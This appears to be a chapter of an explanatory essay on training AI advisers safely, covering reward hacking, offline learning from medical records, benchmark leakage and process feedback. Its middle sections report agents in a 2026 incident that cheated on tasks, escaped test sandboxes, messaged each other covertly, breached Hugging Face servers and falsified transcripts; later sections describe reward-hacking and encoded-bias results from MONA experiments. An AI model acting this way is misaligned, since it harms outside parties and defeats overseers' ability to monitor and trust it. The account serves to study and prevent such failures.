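OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident describes a more recent case from training. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but could send inputs to the original and compare the results. It found a flaw in the setup, got access to the original and copied it into its answer. The scorer gave it full credit for the match, so training made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that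 contributed to the incident.

The harder a task is to solve honestly, the larger the share of rewarded attempts that involve cheating. Suppose honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, cheating succeeds 90% of the time, and the agent cheats in 1% of its attempts. Out of 10,000 attempts, 990 honest ones and 90 dishonest ones earn a reward. Cheating therefore accounts for about 8% of rewarded attempts, eight times its share of all attempts. If the task is impossible to solve honestly, training can reinforce only cheating.

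Large collections of tasks accidentally include some that are impossible. OpenAI describes a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files the agent had no permitted way to reach. It adds that cheating can be hard to distinguish from ingenuity, because users often want the agent to find a hidden shortcut.

A simulated investigation has the same weakness if the adviser can access the file that records the culprit. The developer can keep that file on a separate computer, check that each case is solvable, and reward the adviser for reporting that a case is broken. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes similar changes. The company is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task, and rewards models for asking for clarification or stopping safely when a task cannot be done.

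### When practice reaches the real world

A simulation is harmless only if the AI can't affect systems outside it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given software flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

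The trouble had begun in May, during training, when agents that lacked files they needed started leaving notes for one another in a shared service for installing software. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in that service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that nobody needed to stop the run. After the agents' activity knocked out the service on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as evidence that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

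On 8 July, the agents created a new message board and again reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data.

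METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities and risks of AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

According to METR, the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions, although it also describes agents that kept going long after they had the right answer. The version of the scorer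 that OpenAI used did not check how answers were found, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

This case combined evaluation awareness, reward hacking and impossible tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their board. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join in. Few gave up. As the earlier discussion of abstention suggests, agents have little reason to stop when a test gives no credit for it. Some agents refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing, and one hesitated over an unauthorised step until another agent wrote "GO".

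METR and OpenAI disagree about how well the agents hid their actions. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two claims may refer to different records. METR's staff had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which they acknowledge are often unreliable, to read the transcripts. Their investigation did not cover the training runs, so the evidence that training reinforced the cheating comes only from OpenAI.

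Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, have reached real systems. Anthropic disclosed misconfigured tests in July 2026, and the false tip its model sent to the Philadelphia police came from a practice task on a live web page. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test or fabricated their results. METR wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst cases.

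### What developers changed

OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to its 18 August update. It also extended automated monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff must pause the activity behind a serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

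OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI also measured how often a model attacked outside systems, and found that the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT could make such attacks more than a hundred times rarer. A test result therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and safeguards, and may not hold if any of them changes.

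OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a more formal requirement. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used such arguments, and OpenAI applies the idea before deployment, during training. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

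The main claim of a training safety case for the burglary adviser might be that no error in training can affect a real suspect. The developer would support it with narrower claims, for example that the residents are invented, that the adviser has no connection to police systems, and that someone can stop the training run at any hour. Each claim needs evidence from a check that could have proved it false. A determined but failed attempt to break out would be much stronger evidence of isolation than a network diagram.

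OpenAI has since tried the second kind of test. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes an offline training environment in which OpenAI had its strongest models search for routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. The company used the exercise to strengthen its defences before resuming frontier training. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. It now considers training without live internet access the responsible approach for frontier models. It relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour once it is in use.

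These are the company's own descriptions, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. A model that has never used the live internet in training may also be less prepared for it, which would widen the transfer gap. Such isolation would be less of a problem for an AI adviser for detectives, which has to learn to search bank, phone and camera records. A simulated city like KierstonBench can supply all of these without connecting to any real system.

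## Learning and testing on past records

Offline learning trains a policy only on records of decisions that people have already made. Each record gives the situation, the decision and what followed. An AI system can study old police files on real burglaries, for example, without harming anyone, because it never tries an action of its own during training.

The main difficulty with past records is that they show what followed the decision someone made, but not what would have followed a different one. If a detective arrested a suspect on Monday, the file can't show whether waiting until Friday would have led to a different suspect. Wrong verdicts and unobserved outcomes add to this difficulty, but it would remain even if every recorded outcome were correct.

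### Why rare decisions can look good

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Policies learned from these records recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. They tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died anyway, while there were almost no records of similar patients who went untreated. The algorithm therefore tended to favor an option doctors had rarely tried over treatments with known bad results.

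Chance can have the same effect. Suppose the usual treatment for a serious condition has a 60% survival rate over thousands of records, and doctors have tried each of 20 other doses on just three patients. If the true survival rate for each of these doses is 50%, there is about a 93% chance that all three patients survived on at least one of them. An algorithm that picks the dose with the best record would then choose a worse treatment. More records from the same doctors help only slowly, because those doctors seldom choose the other doses. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) notes that medical records cover only some of the possible combinations of situation and action.

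Conservative methods keep the new policy close to the recorded decisions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) considers only actions that people took fairly often in similar situations. Suppose that in similar cases detectives waited 60% of the time, interviewed the suspect again 25% and made an arrest 15%. If BCQ requires an action to be at least 0.3 times as common as the most common one, the cutoff is 18%, so the AI can recommend waiting or another interview but not an arrest. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) allows every action but lowers the estimated value of those that are rare in the records. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) credits both methods with making offline learning in healthcare more stable.

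A system this cautious will not discover a good strategy that nobody has tried. Silver and Sutton would see that as a serious loss, but Gottesman and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect old records to reveal such a strategy. They would rather use AI to identify the best of the decisions that doctors made. A policy that stays close to detectives' decisions will also copy any mistakes that most detectives make.

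### Estimating results without using the policy

Before anyone uses a new policy, the developer can estimate from past records how well it would have done. This is offline evaluation, and its basic method, importance sampling, has three steps:

1. For each record, calculate how likely the new policy would have been to make the recorded decisions, and how likely the people involved were to make them.
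2. Divide the new policy's probability by the people's probability to get the record's weight.
3. Multiply each outcome by its record's weight and take the average over all the records.

With N records, the estimate is (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N)/N, where R is the outcome of a record and w is its weight. When a record covers several decisions, w is the product of the ratios for each decision.

Suppose each case has two decisions, and clinicians chose the new policy's action 10% of the time at each one. Only about one record in 100 matches the new policy at both steps. If the policy always picks a single action, each matching record has a weight of 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100, and every other record has a weight of zero. Out of 1,000 records, about ten are informative. If ten match and seven of those patients survive, the estimated survival rate is 7 × 100/1,000 = 70%. But if sixteen match and twelve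 survive, the estimate is 120%, which is impossible.

Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible results by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the last example, it gives 12/16, or 75%. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias, and it can't make up for information missing from the records.

The effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of ten. If one has a weight of 1,000 and the other nine have weights of 10, it is only about 1.2, so the estimate depends almost entirely on one patient.

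Long sequences of decisions make the problem much worse. The sepsis patients had an average of 13 decision points. If doctors agreed with a policy 80% of the time at each point, only about 5.5% of the records would match it throughout. Gottesman and colleagues tested their learned policy on 3,855 patients and found that, on average, only 25 had received exactly the treatment it recommended. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

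The patients who matched had also spent far less time in intensive care than the others. With one version of importance sampling, never treating anybody seemed to be the best policy, because the only patients who matched it were healthy enough to need neither drug. A policy of arresting nobody could look just as good if the only cases in which detectives had made no arrests were trivial.

Fitted Q-evaluation makes better use of the data because it doesn't need a whole record to match the new policy. It works backwards from the end of the case. A model learns from the records to predict the outcome of the last decision, then learns how good each earlier decision is, assuming that the new policy makes all the later ones. Suppose the policy always checks a suspect's alibi, searches his home if the alibi fails and drops him if it holds. In the records, half of the alibis fail. Searching after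 a failed alibi is right 80% of the time, and dropping a suspect with a good alibi is right 90% of the time. The policy's estimated success rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85%. The figures for searches can come from cases in which detectives discovered the false alibi by accident. But if detectives never searched after a false alibi, the model's estimate for searches is a guess.

A doubly robust estimate starts with a model's prediction and corrects it using the matching records. If the model predicts good outcomes in 85% of cases, but the rate in the matching cases was ten percentage points lower than it predicted for them, the estimate falls to 75%. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, explain that with enough data, such an estimate is right if either the model or the estimated probabilities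 of people's decisions are correct. They still use it to choose promising policies for further testing, not to guarantee their performance.

Developers can also fill gaps in the records with simulated cases, but this introduces bias. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses real records to correct that bias and calculates a range that should contain the policy's true value. Developers of the burglary adviser could use this method to combine a simulated city with real files. The range may be wide if few detectives have ever done what the adviser recommends.

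### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues published *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, the best-known attempt to learn treatment from records. They developed their system on 17,083 intensive-care admissions and tested it on 79,073 admissions at other hospitals. The system sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. Survival scored +100 and death −100. On the test data, weighted importance sampling gave the AI's policy a median value of 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI's recommendations.

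Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in the original paper's results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They attributed this partly to importance sampling. When a very sick patient died despite proper care, the death counted against the doctors, but it hardly affected the AI's score if the AI had recommended something different. The AI could therefore score higher by recommending different treatment from the doctors' for the sickest patients.

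Jeter and colleagues could not obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the system from the published description. In one patient's record, blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period, and their version recommended no treatment. They also criticised the original system's four-hour intervals, because vasopressors work almost immediately. If a patient's pressure collapsed and recovered within one interval, the data could look as if a doctor had given the drug to a patient with normal pressure. Their reconstruction used one-hour intervals and only patients who had received both treatments, so it does not show exactly what the original system would have done.

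The finding about matching doses is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended by almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses. They also found that recommendations could depend on arbitrary technical choices. When they sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the process from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original only 26% of the time.

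Komorowski and colleagues said from the start that the system needed testing in clinical trials. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four hazards in treating sepsis as part of assessing the system's safety. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment in which doctors saw the AI's suggested doses in 24 patient scenarios. These studies test whether a particular recommendation is dangerous and how a doctor responds to it, which offline evaluation does not.

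### A gain that disappeared

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke patients, shows that an offline evaluation can go wrong even with a better method. It used a registry of 129,033 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals, and its main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after treatment guidelines changed in 2018. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs to prevent clots and lower cholesterol, once soon after each patient's stroke and again at discharge. The final score depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

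Rhee first compared five families of learning methods, including BCQ, CQL and simple imitation of the doctors, using the same reward for all. Rhee found no evidence that any did better than the doctors, then used CQL alone to test how changing the reward affected the result.

Importance sampling was useless here because the effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. CQL and similar methods also estimate how good their own policies are. Across about 450 training runs, these estimates were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

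| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Usual score | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| Usual score, with initial severity removed from the final outcome | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Usual score plus a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Initial severity removed from both the final outcome and the penalty | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

On the usual score, the AI's gain over doctors had a p-value below 0.05, the common threshold for statistical significance, so a researcher who stopped there could have announced that AI outperformed doctors. The gain shrank to +0.0025 (p = 0.291) after Rhee removed the effect of how ill patients were at the start. Even the original gain was only about 4% of a point on the disability scale, since one point is worth about 0.167 in the score.

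Rhee calls the problem reward-embedded confounding. The reward, disability after three months, is supposed to measure what a treatment achieved, but it mostly reflects how severe the stroke was. Because doctors treat severe strokes differently, the effect of severity can look like an effect of treatment in an evaluation.

The same thing could happen with burglaries. Suppose police investigate 100 cases with a clear fingerprint and 100 without, using either a quick search or long surveillance. Whichever method they use, they solve 80% of the fingerprint cases and 20% of the others. They choose a search in 90 of the fingerprint cases and ten of the others, and surveillance in the rest. Searches then succeed 74% of the time and surveillance only 26%. A system that doesn't fully account for fingerprints will recommend searches everywhere, although the choice of method makes no difference.

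Rhee's correction subtracts the outcome expected at the start from the actual outcome. A solved fingerprint case would earn 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 points and an unsolved one would lose 0.8, so these cases average zero. Cases without a fingerprint also average zero, so the apparent advantage of searching disappears. In the stroke study, a model predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and Rhee scored the difference between the prediction and the actual result.

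In theory, this correction should not change the comparison, because it subtracts the same amount from both policies' results for each patient. The drop suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not fully separated severity from treatment. The corrected score also omitted an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, so severity may not explain the whole change. But in a second analysis, which measured disability after one year without the penalty or the bonus in either version, the gain still fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004 after the correction.

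A standard check, the E-value, had not revealed the problem. It measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away a result, and it was very high for the gain of +0.0101. But severity was in the records, and it affected the result through the reward, which the E-value does not account for.

Rhee proposes six checks for studies of this kind:

1. Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the algorithm's own estimate if it is at least twice as high.
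2. Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result.
4. Remove initial severity from the reward and see whether the gain survives.
5. Check the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning.
6. See whether any differences between groups of patients hold up under other methods.

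According to Rhee, the AI Clinician paper and two other widely cited studies did not report fitted Q-evaluation, and none reported the last three checks. Rhee is the study's only author and works for JLK, a medical AI company in Seoul. The checklist comes from one registry, and nobody has yet validated it elsewhere. The hospitals also followed treatment guidelines closely, which left little room for an AI to improve on the doctors. The correction may also have removed some of the real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate.

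A developer could apply the fourth check to a detective's adviser by predicting each case's result from the evidence available on the first day. The developer would then credit the adviser only when a case went better than predicted.

### When the model already knows the answer

Language models may have memorized real cases, just as GPT-4o may have memorized published mysteries. Osorio's file would be a poor test for a model trained on news reports of his release. The model might recommend calling his employer based on those reports, without detecting from the file that nobody had checked his alibi.

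Leakage means that a system being tested has information from after the decision. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes between leakage through the material a model is given and leakage through what it learned in training. Removing later documents from a case file prevents only the first kind.

Remembering even a moderate number of answers can distort a model's score. Suppose a model names the right culprit in 70 of 100 closed cases, but remembers the answers to 40 of them. It has solved only 30 of the 60 cases it didn't know, so its success rate on new cases would probably be closer to 50%.

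*Reading or Remembering?* (2026) studies the same problem in models that read central-bank statements for economic forecasters. A model trained on commentary from 2022 can recall that inflation rose after a 2021 statement instead of inferring it from the statement. One of the paper's tests is to give the model only a date and ask about an outcome reported only in later text. A developer could similarly give the adviser the date and address of a burglary, but no evidence, and ask who did it. A model that has never seen the outcome may still guess better than chance, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model remembered it. The paper therefore also compares versions of a model trained on text up to different dates.

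A model's official training cutoff is not a reliable safeguard. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally denied knowing about later events, but when its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November. It may have guessed, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Paleka and colleagues consider the model's release date a much safer limit, as long as nobody adds later information to its instructions.

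Search tools can leak the answer too. When Paleka and colleagues limited a search for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo to dates before October 2024, one result mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize the group won that month. A search for Wuhan limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic. Pages about the institute may predate the cutoff, but today's search engine ranks them using what people later found important.

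### Hindsight in the choice of cases

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone in 2021 asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be confirmed before 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred in a similar way.

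A related flaw is that questions written from later news reports can give away their answers. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that unless it had happened. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers could get more than 80% right by exploiting such patterns.

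An adviser trained only on solved burglaries would learn that every case has a solution and that it never needs to abstain. The files also include evidence gathered after detectives settled on a suspect, such as his phone records, interviews with his friends and photographs of his car. Deleting the verdict doesn't remove this evidence, so a system could often identify the convicted man by counting the pages about each person.

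A file cut off at an earlier date may still contain the detectives' theory. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem with questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. A model can match human forecasters by copying their published odds. An adviser that repeats the lead detective's opinion would likewise score as well as the detective without adding any information.

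### Learning from forecasts

Forecasting lets developers train a model on real outcomes without letting it act. The forecast doesn't change the outcome, so developers can score any forecast against it, which avoids the central difficulty of offline learning. For example, the outcome of an election is the same whether the model gave the winner a 30% or a 70% chance.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and related news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of larger models such as OpenAI's o1, and its probabilities became much better calibrated. In simulated betting on Polymarket, a prediction market, they estimated that it would have returned more than 10%. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training covered more than 110,000 resolved events and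 used the Brier score as a penalty, but the model worked from information that somebody else had collected.

Later projects have improved on this. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, improving its Brier score by 27% and halving its calibration error. The trained model also beat a version about seven times its size. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) extends the approach to open-ended questions, which are more like asking who committed a burglary than whether a named man did.

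*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find its own evidence, using more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. Filters were meant to block anything published after each question's cutoff date. Calibration improved by 30–40%, and the average number of searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. The trained model beat all four frontier models in the comparison, though one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, was no longer Anthropic's newest. The result is encouraging for an adviser that has to decide which records to request, but it depends on how well the filters worked.

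FutureWorld avoids relying on such filters by using live questions, whose answers nobody knows yet. The developer then has to wait for each result.

The training algorithm can still make forecasts overconfident. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents at several dates before each event, cites earlier research showing that GRPO can do this by dividing by the spread of scores. This is the step that He and colleagues removed because it cancelled the penalty for errors.

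Detectives could provide forecasting questions that resolve within days. Before a laboratory compares a fingerprint, the adviser could give the probability that it belongs to the main suspect. Before a bank sends its records, the adviser could predict whether they will show that the suspect's card was used in another town. If detectives don't see the forecasts, a bad one can't affect the investigation. I think this is more promising than asking the adviser to predict convictions, which would train it to anticipate courts' mistakes. But the adviser would learn only about the checks detectives chose to make, and might remain badly calibrated about suspects they ignored.

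### What a fair test on closed cases needs

The test should use crimes committed after the model's release, and the adviser should have no access to the live internet. The developer should choose cases by report date, such as every burglary reported in March, before knowing which ones police will solve. Some of these cases will lack enough evidence to name anyone, so the test will also measure whether the adviser abstains when it should.

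The developer needs a copy of each file as it stood on a fixed day, including the suspects whom detectives later dropped. Reconstructing the file afterwards is risky because officers may have corrected or reorganised the entries. The adviser should name a suspect or abstain, and errors should be penalised according to the harm they would cause. The developer should compare its answer with the detectives' leading theory on the same day and with the result of a simple rule, such as naming the suspect with the longest criminal record.

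Correct answers on burglaries by the same person should not count as separate successes. Suppose a test contains 20 linked burglaries, and the evidence points equally to two men. An adviser that names the same man every time has a 50% chance of getting all 20 right. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasting benchmarks reward such gambles, because a lucky gambler can easily outscore a forecaster who gives honest probabilities. The developer also needs to keep linked cases together when dividing files between training and testing, because a confession in a training file could reveal the answer to a test case.

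The developer also needs independent evidence of who was guilty, such as DNA, which leaves far fewer cases to test on. If police clear 12% of 1,000 burglaries, 120 cases will have an official answer, and only some of those will have independent confirmation. For most of the other 880, the developer can't score the adviser's conclusion, but an experienced detective could still judge whether it followed from the evidence.

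## Using human review in place of outcomes

A detective can grade an AI's investigative plan before anyone carries it out. If the plan would lead officers to arrest the wrong man, the detective gives it a low grade, and the AI learns from that grade without the man being arrested.

### How grades become training

Suppose somebody broke into a house on a weekday afternoon, and the file names a main suspect with an old conviction. The adviser writes a plan and does nothing else. It proposes to:

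1. request the readings of the street's plate camera from 1 to 4 p.m.;
2. ask the suspect's employer whether he was at work;
3. find out where the victim's nephew was, since he has a key;
4. request six months of the suspect's bank statements;
5. recommend an arrest if the camera recorded the suspect's car, and otherwise close the case.

The reviewer grades each step from 0 to 1 against a rubric, a written list of what a good step must do. The criteria might include whether a step could clear the suspect as well as incriminate him, whether the plan rules out other people who had the opportunity, whether each request is as narrow as possible, and whether the evidence at the stopping point would justify what happens next.

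The first three steps might get 1 each. The fourth might get 0.3, because a burglary on one afternoon hardly justifies six months of bank records. The last gets 0, because a single misread plate could lead to an arrest. A better final step would drop the suspect if his employer confirmed he was at work, recommend an arrest only if two independent records placed him at the house, and otherwise abstain.

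The developer then has to combine the grades. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as the sum of the grades of the steps, which here is 3.3. But ten more harmless requests would raise the sum to 13.3, and the unjustified arrest would hardly affect it. If the plan instead gets the grade of its worst step, it gets 0 until the adviser fixes the arrest.

A detective who spends ten minutes on each plan needs about 330 hours to grade 2,000 of them. Reinforcement learning might require 200,000 graded plans, which would take about 33,000 hours. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the grade a reviewer would give. The adviser writes several plans for each file, the reward model grades them, and training makes the plans with above-average grades more likely.

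The reward model only imitates the reviewer, so it can learn the wrong criteria. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased or badly calibrated, and the system in training can exploit their mistakes. If the plans that detectives liked usually mentioned a second suspect, the reward model might score any such plan highly, and the adviser would learn to add someone whom no detective would seriously suspect. To catch this, the reviewer should regularly grade a fresh sample of the plans that the reward model scores highest, and the developer should retrain the reward model on those grades.

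### Grading steps or results

Most of the evidence on process feedback comes from mathematics, where researchers can check the final answer and so measure whether grading the steps leads to correct answers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that outcome scores were enough to get the final answers right and needed fewer human labels. To get the reasoning right, they needed process feedback or a reward model that approximated it. Their best system reduced the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning from 14.0% in earlier work to 3.4%.

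That difference matters more to a detective than to a schoolteacher. If training scored only outcomes, an adviser that named the right burglar would get full reward even if its only reason was his criminal record.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels than the earlier study. People marked each step of a solution as right or wrong, a reward model learned to predict their marks, and the researchers used it to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. It picked correct solutions about 8% more often than a reward model trained on final answers, according to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Lightman and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier study to scale. Feedback on steps does about as well as feedback on final answers when there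 are few step labels and many outcome labels, and it does better as the number of step labels grows.

Recent studies have mostly found similar results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports training small language models on school mathematics and testing them on 1,319 questions. The models answered 33.1% correctly before training, 53.8% after training with rewards for outcomes, and 63.7% after training with rewards for steps (process feedback). Mixtures of the two rewards did worse than process feedback alone, and a mixture with 10% process feedback scored 49.3%, lower than outcome rewards alone. It isn't obvious why a little process feedback should hurt, so the smaller differences may be partly noise.

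*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) studies agents that analyse data, a task closer to detective work. An agent trained with process rewards scored 78.7% and 64.8% on two benchmarks, beating one trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-trained agent settled into a narrow range of behaviour after about 200 training steps and stopped improving, while the other kept trying different approaches and its reward kept rising.

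Uesato and colleagues suggest using outcome scores when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. Criminal investigation has no such measure, so it calls for process feedback. It also lacks the known correct answers that let these researchers check their graders. A developer could instead check graders in a simulated city, by having detectives grade plans there and seeing whether the plans they preferred found the culprit more often. If they didn't, the developer would need to rewrite the rubric before the adviser learned from it.

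### Approving steps in advance

Process feedback can still go wrong if training also rewards a step for the grades that later steps receive. Suppose the adviser first summarises a case file for a supervisor, then recommends either an arrest or more inquiries. The supervisor sees only the summary. She gives a complete summary 0.9 and the recommendation to make more inquiries 0.5. She gives a summary that leaves out the suspect's alibi 0.8, since it reads well, and then gives the recommendation to arrest him 1, because the case looks overwhelming. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the grades, which total 1.4 with the complete summary and 1.8 without the alibi, so it teaches the adviser to leave alibis out.

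*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training adjusts each step using only the reward for that step, so the complete summary scores higher, 0.9 to 0.8. On its own, this would produce a system that never lays groundwork, so the reviewer also gives credit for a step that seems likely to help later. Checking the nephew's whereabouts earns approval because a detective can see why it might matter, whether or not it later does. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, tested the method in three artificial settings.

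In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another if the program passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on proper tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

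In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The data was deliberately set up so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with that decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model stopped mentioning nationality but conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its decisions then followed the tone. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference. A policing adviser that must ignore a suspect's ethnicity could also learn to convey it through tone, and a reviewer reading one summary at a time would probably not notice.

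In the third setting, a simple agent had to push a box into a hole in view of a camera. The game was supposed to end after one box, but an agent trained to look far ahead blocked the camera with one box to score with both. The MONA agent pushed in only one. When the researchers added errors to the approval scores, the MONA agent sometimes had to look a few moves ahead to complete the task, but they could still find a number of moves at which it performed well without cheating.

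The protection depends on the reviewer judging the plan itself, not its outcome. In the loan setting, the researchers tried basing approval for the rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make after reading it, and the model soon learned to signal nationality to the copy. A developer would lose most of the benefit in the same way by running each plan for investigating a burglary to the end in a simulated city and approving the early steps of the plans that led to the culprit.

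A system trained with MONA learns only what its reviewers approve in advance, so it would be unlikely to discover a good strategy that they don't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, which AlphaGo played in 2016 and which expert Go players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. This is Silver and Sutton's objection to human prejudgement again, and Farquhar and colleagues largely accept it. They think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems, where better monitoring should come first, but they make an exception for developers who can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures. Developers of an AI that can send people to jail seem to qualify. Even a brilliant detective method would also be hard to defend in court if no detective understood it.

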